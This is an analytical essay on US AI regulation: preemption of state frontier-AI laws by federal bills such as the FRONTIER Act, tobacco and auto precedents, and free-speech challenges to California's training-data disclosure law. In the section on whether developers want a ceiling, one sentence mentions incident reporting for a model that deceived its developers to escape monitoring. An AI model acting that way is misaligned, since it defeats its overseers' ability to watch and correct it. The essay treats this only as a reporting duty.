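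But powers borrowed from laws written for other purposes tend to come with the wrong remedy. The FDA's act seemed to allow only a ban, which nobody wanted. Export law sorts users by nationality, which has little to do with whether they are dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to tell its users apart by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a French hospital could not. Companies also cannot plan around powers that officials use on one company at a time. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described this as a source of major uncertainty. And officials can use a broad power against a critic, as Lin found that Hegseth had done.

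Using powers that Congress granted for other purposes is defensible for a few weeks in an emergency, especially if officials publish their reasons. It is a poor permanent system, and the better it seems to work, the less reason Congress has to pass a law designed for the problem.

Suppose a federal agency, without a new statute on AI models, orders a developer to withhold a model from the American public, and the developer sues. If a court rules on the agency's authority, there is about a 75% chance that the first ruling will go against the agency. The figure would be higher if the D.C. Circuit had not deferred to the Pentagon in September. The estimate excludes orders that cover only foreign nationals, because export law gives the government much stronger authority there. The forecast may well never be tested, since in June both companies found it quicker to cooperate.

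## Federal override: how weak national rules blocked stricter ones

The 2009 tobacco statute was stronger than the FDA rule that the Supreme Court had struck down, but Congress's first cigarette law, in 1965, replaced an agency's blunt health warning with a milder one and stopped states from demanding more. A national rule that blocks stricter state rules is a ceiling, and one that allows them is a floor. Cigarette companies and car makers later used federal rules as a defence against lawsuits by injured customers, and several AI developers now want Congress to override state AI laws.

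### The warning that Congress softened

On 11 January 1964 the surgeon general, the government's leading public health official, reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Within a week the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, proposed a rule. The final version, issued in June, would have required cigarette companies to disclose on every pack and in every advertisement that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases".

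Several states began writing rules too. Cigarette companies had resisted any warning, but they preferred a single label from Congress to the FTC's text plus a different label in each state. At Congress's request the FTC delayed its rule, and in July 1965 President Johnson signed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. The new label read "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", with no reference to death or cancer. The act required no warning in advertisements and barred the FTC and the states from requiring one until July 1969.

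As that date approached, the FTC again proposed warnings in advertisements, the federal broadcasting regulator proposed taking cigarette commercials off the air, and the California Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising altogether. Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which banned radio and television commercials from January 1971 and slightly strengthened the label. The Act also rewrote the limit on the states and made it permanent, so that they could impose no "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes.

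The FTC finally got warnings into advertisements in 1972, by settling with the companies. It had planned to have them there by July 1965.

### Cipollone: which claims survived

The 1969 clause does not mention lawsuits by smokers, but the companies argued that it blocked them. They reasoned that if a jury can make a company pay because its advertisements lacked a stronger warning, state law in effect requires that warning.

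Rose Cipollone of New Jersey started smoking in 1942, sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages award against a cigarette company. An appeals court threw it out, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992).

Justice John Paul Stevens considered each claim separately. He asked whether the legal duty the company had allegedly broken was a requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health that state law imposed on advertising or promotion. A claim failed only if its duty matched every part of that description.

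| Claim | Duty behind it | Result after the 1969 law |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn in advertisements | Print more or clearer warnings | Blocked |
| Failure to test or research the product | Study its dangers properly | Survived |
| Breach of express warranty | Keep a promise the company chose to make | Survived |
| Fraud by undermining the label | Avoid advertisements that play down the health risk | Blocked |
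| Fraud by false statement | Tell the truth about important facts | Survived |
| Concealment outside advertising | Disclose facts to, for example, a state agency | Survived |
| Conspiracy | Do not agree with others to commit fraud | Survived |

The warranty claim survived because a warranty is a promise the company chooses to make, not a requirement of state law. The fraud claim over false statements survived because the duty not to lie applies to every seller and isn't specific to smoking.

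Only three other justices shared this view of the 1969 act. Three more thought the clause blocked none of the claims, and two thought it blocked all of them. The claims that the first four justices would allow therefore survived by seven votes to two, and those they would block failed by six votes to three.

The 1965 act, which governed the years before the second law, barred only requirements to include a "statement", and the Court read this as covering laws and regulations but not damages claims. So smokers could still sue over missing warnings in advertisements from 1966 to 1969, but not in later ones. Justice Harry Blackmun objected that nothing in the 1969 debates suggested that Congress meant to take away injured people's right to sue. He was probably right about what legislators intended, but the text they passed was broad enough to take away that right.

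The Cipollone family dropped the case later that year, after nine years of litigation that cost their lawyers millions of dollars. Other smokers could still sue for fraud and concealment, and those claims mattered a great deal once the companies' internal documents came out.

The clause also blocked state regulations. In 2001 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down Massachusetts's limits on outdoor cigarette advertising near schools and playgrounds. Congress gave states back some of this power in the 2009 statute, which lets them restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content.

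### Light cigarettes

*Altria Group v. Good* (2008) tested Stevens's distinction between warning and lying. Smokers in Maine sued Philip Morris under the state's general law against unfair trade practices, saying the company had deceived them by selling cigarettes as "light" and lower in tar. They alleged that the company knew smokers of light brands cover the filter's air holes and inhale more deeply, and so take in about as much tar as they would from regular cigarettes.

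Philip Morris replied that the claim was really about health, since people care how much tar a cigarette contains only because of health. The Court ruled 5–4 for the smokers. Stevens, writing again, held that the duty not to deceive customers is not "based on smoking and health", even if the deception concerns health.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the dissenters, thought the distinction between failing to warn and deceiving was unworkable. He had a point. A competent lawyer can often restate "you failed to warn me" as "you misled me", so this type of override is easier to get around than it looks. But the smokers still had to prove deception, which is harder than proving that a warning was too weak, and a judge later refused to let them sue as a class.

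### Geier and Williamson: when a choice of equipment protects the maker

The 1966 car safety act bars states from setting any safety standard that differs from a federal standard on the same subject. But it also preserves damages suits, by providing that complying with a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability under common law, the law judges have built up through past cases.

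In 1992 Alexis Geier hit a tree in Washington, D.C., while driving a 1987 Honda Accord. She was wearing her belt, but the car had no airbag, and she was badly hurt. She argued that Honda had been negligent in selling the car without one. Elizabeth Dole's 1984 rule required only a tenth of a manufacturer's 1987 cars to have any passive restraint, and the restraint did not have to be an airbag.

Honda won by five votes to four in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000). Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, found that the text of the federal auto safety act did not block the suit. But a state-law claim also fails if it obstructs a federal purpose, and Breyer concluded that Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole had wanted a gradual introduction and a mix of devices. She feared a public backlash if every car had airbags at once, and she wanted companies to try alternatives. Breyer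 reasoned that a jury verdict that every 1987 car needed an airbag would have defeated that plan. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought that Dole had set a minimum that manufacturers were free to exceed, and that judges should not infer an override that Congress had not written.

Breyer describes the rule accurately, but the mix of restraints it allowed was partly a concession to the car makers that had fought the mandate. That concession then protected them from lawsuits by people hurt in cars without airbags.

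Eleven years after *Geier*, the Court went the other way in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 crash in Utah while riding in a middle-row aisle seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan. The seat had only a lap belt, and her family argued that Mazda should have fitted a shoulder belt too. The federal rule let manufacturers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in such seats. California's courts dismissed the suit because of *Geier*, but all eight justices who took part disagreed.

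Breyer explained that this time the choice had served no federal goal. Regulators had not required shoulder belts in those seats mainly because they did not think the benefit justified the cost. Almost every safety rule reflects a judgment about cost, so if such a judgment were enough to block lawsuits, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum.

In both cases the Court also reached the result the federal government's lawyers had asked for. Breyer relied on the Transportation Department's account of what its rules were for. An administration can therefore influence whether an old rule blocks new lawsuits, although judges give an agency's account less weight if it has changed.

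### When Congress overrides the states

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, examines how Congress has divided power with the states over technologies from aviation to genetically modified food. It finds that Congress seldom overrides state law without putting a federal rule in its place, and rarely takes over a whole policy area. Federal action is most likely when several states have begun to regulate and industry fears many state rules more than one national rule.

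Car emissions rules followed this path. California set the first American limits in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Manufacturers at first argued that only California needed such rules. After New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits, manufacturers called for a national standard. Congress authorised federal limits in 1965. In 1967 it overrode state limits but let California apply for permission to keep stricter ones, which left manufacturers with two standards, the most they had found they could manage.

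Food companies did much the same in the late 1980s, when many states were considering labelling bills. State officials feared that a national law would be weak and poorly enforced, so legislators wrote tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change. The George H. W. Bush administration, which had doubted the need for an override, then supported one.

A weak federal rule can also replace a stricter state one. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a much weaker federal requirement that overrode it. No other state had such a law in force, but about half had bills or ballot measures pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins partly defend the override because most experts saw no extra risk in the food.

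A partial exception in the study is the 1978 law in which Congress cut back federal control of airlines and barred states from regulating fares and routes. It left safety rules in place but replaced state price regulation with almost nothing. Fu and Phillips-Robins mention a 2018 Supreme Court ruling on sports betting, under which Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate and must instead regulate private companies. In that ruling, the Court treated the airline law as valid because it gave airlines a right to set their own prices. So a carefully worded federal law could probably free AI developers from state rules without imposing any duties on them, and the obstacle to such a law is mostly political.

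### Two attempts at an override with no replacement

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to do roughly that with AI. A clause in their budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems for ten years. Senators seeking a compromise shortened the ban to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Republican governors and attorneys general had opposed the ban, as had child-safety groups.

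Supporters tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach an override to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes, but the final text left it out.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. California had the most to lose, since it had enacted more AI rules than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The order set agencies several tasks:

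| Agency | Task | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Done in January |
| Commerce Department | List objectionable state laws | 11 March 2026 | Still overdue in June |
| FTC | Explain when its ban on deception overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still overdue in June |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Could not start on schedule without the list |

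The missed deadlines probably changed little. An FTC policy statement is not binding, and a communications regulator that claimed power over AI models would face the same objections to its authority that defeated the FDA in 2000. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these moves, arguing that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right about presidential orders, but an agency can override state law with a valid regulation if Congress has given it power over the subject.

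The order led the government to intervene in Colorado and Minnesota, but it deterred few legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that, six months later, states were increasingly passing AI laws.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI framework. It asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and to override unduly burdensome state laws, while leaving states their general powers over matters such as fraud, child protection and the siting of data centres. It also advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. The proposal left states more power than the 2025 ban, but it still offered little on the safety of the most capable models in exchange for overriding state laws.

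### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 ban, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In exchange, it would have imposed federal duties on the companies that develop the most capable models.

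Much of the federal draft came from state law. In the legal analysis *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) noted that parts of the draft copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. But the draft went further than SB 53 by letting the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for companies' safety documents and having it license the auditors who check them. Under SB 53, Bullock pointed out, a company such as xAI can comply by publishing a bare, general framework.

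Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the override during seven weeks of consultation. In July they introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* and Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) set out the two versions:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State rules overridden | Any that specifically target the development of AI models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
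| State rules preserved | General laws, damages claims, rules on use | General laws, rules on use, laws protecting minors, state purchasing |
| Length of override | Three years | No end date in the summary |
| Audits | Licensed auditors, every six months | Yearly audit; licensed verifiers also assess the largest developers continuously |
| Power to halt a dangerous model | None | Commerce can issue 45-day and 90-day orders |

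The draft would have given companies up to a year to hire their first licensed auditor, according to Lori Trahan's office's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), and its audit requirement would have expired three years after enactment. A developer could therefore have gone three years without state development laws but faced federal audits for as little as two. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, asked for the new bill to fix a similar problem by leaving state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Its request appears among otherwise favourable comments in Lori Trahan's office's *What They're Saying*.

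The FRONTIER Act would also limit the federal government by making Commerce's emergency power the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration arguably used export controls for that purpose with Anthropic's models in June. A president could no longer do that under the act, though officials could still cite a different reason.

### Three claims under the June draft

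Judges would probably apply the draft as Stevens applied the cigarette law, by identifying the legal duty behind each claim and checking whether the clause covers it. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as "tested for teenagers" without having run any tests, and the chatbot encourages a 15-year-old to hurt herself. Her state requires developers to test AI models for this danger before release.

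The state's attorney general sues under the testing law, which requires testing a model before release. The draft defined development to include evaluating a model before deployment and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds, and the state's law applies only to AI. The claim fails because the duty to test fits every part of the clause.

The attorney general also sues over the advertisement under the state's general consumer-protection law. This claim survives because the law's duty not to deceive customers applies equally to companies selling any product. As in the light-cigarettes case, it does not matter that the false statement concerned safety.

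Her parents sue for negligence, arguing that the company should have trained the chatbot to respond differently. Under *Cipollone*, a damages award can count as a state requirement, and this one would pressure the company to change how it trains its models. But the clause itself does not block the claim, because the duty to take reasonable care is general and the draft preserved common-law remedies.

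*Geier* gives the company a second defence, because Honda won that case even though Congress had preserved damages suits. The company could argue that Congress deliberately let each developer choose its own risk thresholds, so a jury should not choose them. After *Williamson*, it would have to show that this freedom served a federal purpose and was not just a gap in the rules. That would be hard, because the federal thresholds concern catastrophes, not harm to one teenager. The argument would be stronger if the lawsuit followed a catastrophe, so the people harmed in the worst accidents might have the most trouble suing.

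The draft would have given licensed auditors much stronger protection. Someone hurt in a catastrophe could have sued an auditor only for wilful misconduct, and would have had to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

The state could try to save its testing law by rewriting it as a ban on offering untested chatbots to minors, since the draft left the regulation of product sales to the states. Bullock expects courts to reject many such rewrites. In 2012 the Supreme Court rejected a similar move by California, which had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court found that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. The law firm DLA Piper was more optimistic in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* and expected chatbot laws to survive. Because the FRONTIER Act preserves laws that protect minors, even the original testing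 law would probably stand under it.

### Fifty sets of rules, or one

The case for a single standard is strongest for model development, because a company sells the same model everywhere and cannot easily train a different version for each state. Fu and Phillips-Robins make this argument, and add that the federal government can more easily hire people who understand the most dangerous capabilities. Illinois has passed an audit law, but Bullock doubts that the state could run a demanding audit programme for technology companies based elsewhere.

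Differing state rules cost AI companies less than one might expect in a country of 50 states, because only three states have frontier AI laws and those laws are closely related. California gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A company that reports everything within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. The cost would rise sharply if one state required a design that another prohibited, but no frontier laws conflict in that way yet.

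States also find out what works. Colorado tried a broad law on algorithmic discrimination, no other state copied it in full, and Colorado later replaced it. California tried a disclosure law, two other states followed, and Congress then borrowed the text. A federal override in 2024 would have prevented both experiments. Bullock's main worry about the June draft was that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more capable.

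An exception like California's for car emissions might keep most of the benefits of both national uniformity and state regulation. Companies would face at most two standards, and one state could still set stricter rules than Congress. Most of the leading American AI developers are based in California, so its legislature would also be regulating its own industry.

### Do developers want a ceiling?

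In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Critics often suspect that developers who call for national rules want this.

AI companies' public statements don't show whether they want strong rules or just want to get rid of state rules, because a company with either goal will ask for "a national standard". A company's position on a proposal that offers only one of these helps show which it wants. The ban proposed in 2025 would have overridden state laws without adding federal rules, while California's SB 53 imposed rules with no override.

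Most of the industry favoured the override. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed senators to keep the ban, according to press reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund of more than $100 million that campaigned for a national framework and against the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act.

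Anthropic took the opposite side in both cases. Dario Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument", and the company endorsed SB 53. Yet the confidential bill Anthropic circulated in 2026 would also have overridden some state laws, and the company admitted the wording was not precise enough. So the charge is fair for most large developers, and even Anthropic, which has supported state rules most consistently, wanted some limit on them.

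Industry support for federal rules that block stricter state ones does not necessarily mean the federal rules will be weak. Food companies wanted such rules too, and got strict labels. What matters most is how strict the federal rules are. On catastrophic risk, the June draft was mostly stricter than the state laws it would have replaced, because of the licensed audits and the Commerce Department's power to set standards. It was weaker in places. Companies would normally have had 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York, and they would not have had to report a model that deceived its developers to escape monitoring. The FRONTIER Act added a version of that reporting duty.

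Haworth's criticism is stronger on child safety and consumer protection, where the draft put some state laws at risk and offered no federal rules in return. The sponsors seem to have accepted this. After they narrowed the override, the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Bullock had called the draft harmful on balance, but later called the FRONTIER Act by far the best AI safety bill yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the override and to the lack of a protected route for whistleblowers in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

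### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor when Saxena wrote *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 dies with the current Congress and has to be reintroduced.

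Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). A ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them, like the one proposed in 2025, now has almost no chance. Democrats on a House AI commission had complained that even the June draft was too weak for the present situation. But Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. Londono (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto to push Congress towards lighter rules.

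Each side can therefore block what the other wants most, much as in 1965 and 1967. Congress gave industry a single national rule on cigarettes, car emissions, food labels and genetically modified food, and each time it limited what states could add. These cases are not a fair sample, because Fu and Phillips-Robins were studying overrides, and Congress has also passed many federal minimums that leave states free to go further. But most of the companies affected will ask for an override, and the president has made one a priority.

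If Congress passes binding safety duties for frontier developers before the end of 2028, there is about an 85% chance that the law will also bar states from imposing stricter duties on at least one subject it covers. The forecast would be right even if the bar were temporary, but wrong if the law set only minimum standards. If Congress passes nothing, which is quite possible, the forecast will be untested and state laws will stay in force unless a court blocks them.

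## Free speech: from cigarette warnings to AI disclosure laws

A national AI law would settle many arguments about preemption, but companies could still challenge it on free-speech grounds, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. In 2009 Congress ordered cigarette makers to print pictures of the effects of smoking on every pack. The companies sued, and more than 17 years later American packs still appear to carry only text warnings. The state laws on frontier developers also work largely by making companies publish information, so rulings about cigarette packs now matter to AI companies.

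### Two tests for commercial speech

Laws that restrict or compel speech because of its content normally face strict scrutiny, a compelling-interest test that few laws pass. Advertising and other commercial speech get less protection, and two Supreme Court rulings from the 1980s set out how much less.

In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York regulator's ban on an electricity company promoting electricity use. The Court held that a government may limit truthful advertising for a legal product if it has a substantial interest, the limit directly advances that interest, and the limit is no broader than necessary. The ban was meant to save energy, which was a substantial interest, and less advertising would probably mean less demand. But the ban also stopped the company from advertising efficient equipment such as heat pumps, so it was broader than necessary. Under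 this test, called intermediate scrutiny, the government in practice needs evidence that its rule works and a reason for not choosing a milder one.

*Zauderer* (1985) dealt with a duty to add information. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that women injured by a contraceptive device would owe him no legal fees if they lost. The state disciplined him partly for leaving out that they might still owe court costs. The Court upheld that part of the punishment because a business loses little by stating a plain fact about its own services. A government may therefore require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and do not burden the business unduly. A government rarely needs studies to pass this test.

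Companies facing a disclosure law therefore argue that the required statement is an opinion, is controversial, or has little to do with any sale. If they persuade a judge, the government has to meet *Central Hudson* or strict scrutiny instead. Judges also disagree about whether *Zauderer* covers disclosures with a purpose other than preventing deception.

### The 1,000-foot rule

In 1999 the Massachusetts attorney general banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground and made shops near schools keep indoor advertisements at least five feet above the floor. Federal law overrode the limits on cigarette advertising, so in *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001) the Supreme Court applied *Central Hudson* only to cigars and smokeless tobacco.

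Massachusetts had studies linking advertising to teenage tobacco use, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that the outdoor limit would help. The state lost because the limit was too broad. The 1,000-foot zones covered 87% to 91% of Boston, Worcester and Springfield, so in the big cities the rule came close to a total ban on telling adults about a legal product. O'Connor did not accept that the five-foot rule would help, because some children are taller than five feet and shorter children can look up.

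The Court upheld a requirement that shops keep tobacco behind the counter because the rule governed how shops sold the product, not any message. AI regulators can use the same distinction between sales practices and speech.

### Seventeen years without a picture

In the 2009 tobacco act, Congress wrote nine new text warnings, including "Smoking can kill you", and ordered the FDA to add colour pictures. The text and picture together had to fill the top half of the front and back of each pack. In June 2011 the FDA chose nine images, including a man exhaling smoke through a hole in his throat and a corpse with staples in its chest. It also added a quitting helpline number to each.

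Five cigarette companies sued, and in August 2012 the D.C. Circuit ruled for them 2–1. Judge Janice Rogers Brown held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the warnings did not correct any misleading claim and the pictures were meant more to shock smokers into quitting than to inform them. Under *Central Hudson*, the FDA had to show that the pictures would reduce smoking, and Brown wrote that it had not offered "a shred of evidence" that they would. The FDA's own analysis predicted that the smoking rate would fall by 0.088 percentage points, or roughly 200,000 people, but the agency could not statistically distinguish that effect from zero.

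Another appeals court had upheld the act's picture requirement five months earlier, reasoning that at least some pictures could be factual. Congress's order therefore stood, but the FDA had no pictures to use. In 2013 the government decided to design new ones instead of going to the Supreme Court. A year later, in a case about labels showing where meat came from, the full D.C. Circuit abandoned the idea that *Zauderer* covers only the prevention of deception. That idea had been half of the reasoning that defeated the FDA.

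Public health groups sued the FDA over its delay in 2016, and a Massachusetts judge ordered it to finish new warnings by March 2020. The FDA published 11 that month, with realistic drawings such as a woman with a large growth on her neck. It now justified the pictures by saying they would help people understand the risks of smoking, and it had run studies to check that people learned something from them. Under this justification, it no longer had to prove that the warnings would make anyone quit.

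The companies sued again in Texas, where Judge J. Campbell Barker postponed the rule several times and then struck it down in December 2022 on free-speech grounds. The Fifth Circuit, which is often skeptical of regulators, reversed him in March 2024. It held that the warnings were factual and uncontroversial under *Zauderer*, and that a true picture is still factual even if it upsets people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal that November.

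Barker still had to decide the companies' other claims. In January 2025 he postponed the rule again, this time because he thought the FDA had probably exceeded its authority by issuing 11 warnings when Congress had written nine.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 to June 2011 | 2 years | FDA chose the first pictures |
| June 2011 to March 2013 | 1 year 9 months | Companies sued and won; the government gave up |
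| March 2013 to March 2020 | 7 years | FDA prepared a second set, in the end under a judge's deadline |
| March 2020 to March 2024 | 4 years | Companies won in Texas and lost in the Fifth Circuit |
| March 2024 to January 2025 | 10 months | Supreme Court refused the case; companies pressed their other claims |
| January 2025 to December 2026 | 1 year 11 months | Barker's postponement, with no sign that any pack carries a picture |

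The companies' lawsuits took up about eight and a half of these 17 and a half years, although the pandemic caused part of the wait after 2020. Lawsuits caused a much shorter delay in the airbag dispute, partly because NHTSA only had to replace a test dummy. The cigarette companies challenged the message itself, and the FDA needed years to design a new one and gather evidence for it. The companies eventually lost the free-speech argument but still kept the pictures off their packs.

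### What AB 2013 requires

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of its training data that covers 12 topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the list from the court's order. Most topics are plain facts, such as who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether the developer paid for them, whether they include copyrighted works or personal information, and when the developer collected them. A few require the developer to explain how the data serves the system's intended purpose and why it cleaned or modified the data.

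The law reaches back to systems released since January 2022. It exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence. Legislators set no penalty, and the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a short summary of its own data the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company made three constitutional arguments.

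xAI argued that the First Amendment protects a company's choice to withhold facts as well as opinions. Its best authority is a 1988 ruling in which the Supreme Court struck down a law making professional fundraisers tell donors what share of the money had reached charity. The Court applied strict scrutiny even though that share is a plain number. But it regarded an appeal for charity as fully protected speech, and it is harder to describe the sale of a chatbot subscription that way. xAI also argued that California was targeting viewpoints, since the exemptions favour some uses of AI over others and a legislative document on the bill mentioned data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". If the true purpose was to push developers towards data that officials consider unbiased, the law would be regulating what Grok says. Finally, xAI argued that the summaries would not help consumers, who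 care how a model performs.

The second argument concerns trade secrets. The Constitution bars the government from taking private property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. xAI says a rival who knew the sources and sizes of its datasets could copy its models.

Here xAI cites a tobacco case. In the 1990s Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck the law down as a taking, because a recipe loses its value once competitors can read it. Supporters of AB 2013 compare it to a food label, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California, called the summary "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". The comparison helps the state on free speech, but on trade secrets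 it lets xAI reply that Massachusetts was not allowed to publish an ingredient list. California's better answer is that a general summary reveals much less than a list of ingredients for each brand.

xAI's third argument is vagueness. Legislators did not define "dataset" or "data point", and they made the list of topics open-ended. xAI complained that it could not tell whether its summaries must be "100 words or 100 pages".

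### Judge Bernal's ruling

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He agreed that xAI was entitled to sue, since the state would not promise not to enforce the law against the company, but he found at this stage that xAI was unlikely to win on any of its claims.

xAI's trade secret argument described the industry in general and said little about xAI itself. Its complaint conceded that many companies' datasets overlap and never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. Naming the secrets in a public filing would have revealed them, but companies routinely file such details under seal. The vagueness claim did not persuade Bernal either, because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

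Bernal took the speech claim more seriously. A law that makes a company address the public directly usually gets strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit unless the speech is commercial. He decided that the summaries were commercial speech because people can use them to choose between AI models. A buyer might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained its model on medical data. He traced the remark about biases to a labour federation that had supported the bill, and saw nothing in the act itself meant to influence models' output.

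The judge then applied the *Central Hudson* test. He was inclined to think that the required facts would satisfy *Zauderer*, but noted that the Supreme Court has seldom used that test outside misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But a trial might show that they are of little use, or that California could have required less. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood it needed for an injunction.

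That remark matters because of a tension in the state's position. The summaries that companies have posted are very general. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partner data and user information, and an illustrator could not use its summary to find out whether a particular drawing was included. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI will struggle to show that complying would reveal a secret, as Sokhansanj (2026) observed in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. But the less a summary reveals, the harder it is for the state to prove under *Central Hudson* that the summary helps anyone. California would mostly escape this problem under *Zauderer*, so the choice of test matters more to the state than Bernal's result.

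### The appeal and two earlier rulings

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

Two Ninth Circuit precedents support different outcomes. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Musk's social network challenged a California law that made large platforms report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and what they did about each. A trial judge thought *Zauderer* covered the reports. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that the law probably failed strict scrutiny. It reasoned that defining disinformation means taking a position on a political dispute, and that the reports contained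 little about the terms of any transaction. California settled in early 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

The more recent precedent came nine days before xAI's argument. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, business groups challenged two California climate laws, which cover about 1,971 and 2,675 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The judges divided the required disclosures, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains:

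- Companies probably have to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. These are facts about the business that matter to investors, so intermediate scrutiny applies, and the judges accepted studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.
- Companies probably do not have to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, because those depend on other people's conduct and have too weak a link to any investment.
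- Companies probably do not have to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, which the majority thought would force them to answer a speculative and contested policy question.

AB 2013 looks much more like the first group than the reports in *X Corp.* A developer knows how much data it used and whether it paid for it, and can state both without taking a position on a disputed issue. xAI could argue that other people created the data, just as suppliers create their own emissions, but that argument seems weak because the developer chose the data and built its product from it. The explanations of purpose are closer to opinion, and a panel that wanted a compromise could block only those topics.

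A three-judge panel normally has to follow the court's earlier published rulings, so *Sanchez* should help California unless a larger group of judges rehears it. One judge dissented in part, and further review is likely. The judges in *Sanchez* did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied. If xAI's panel does the same, California would keep its law but still have to prove at trial that the summaries are useful.

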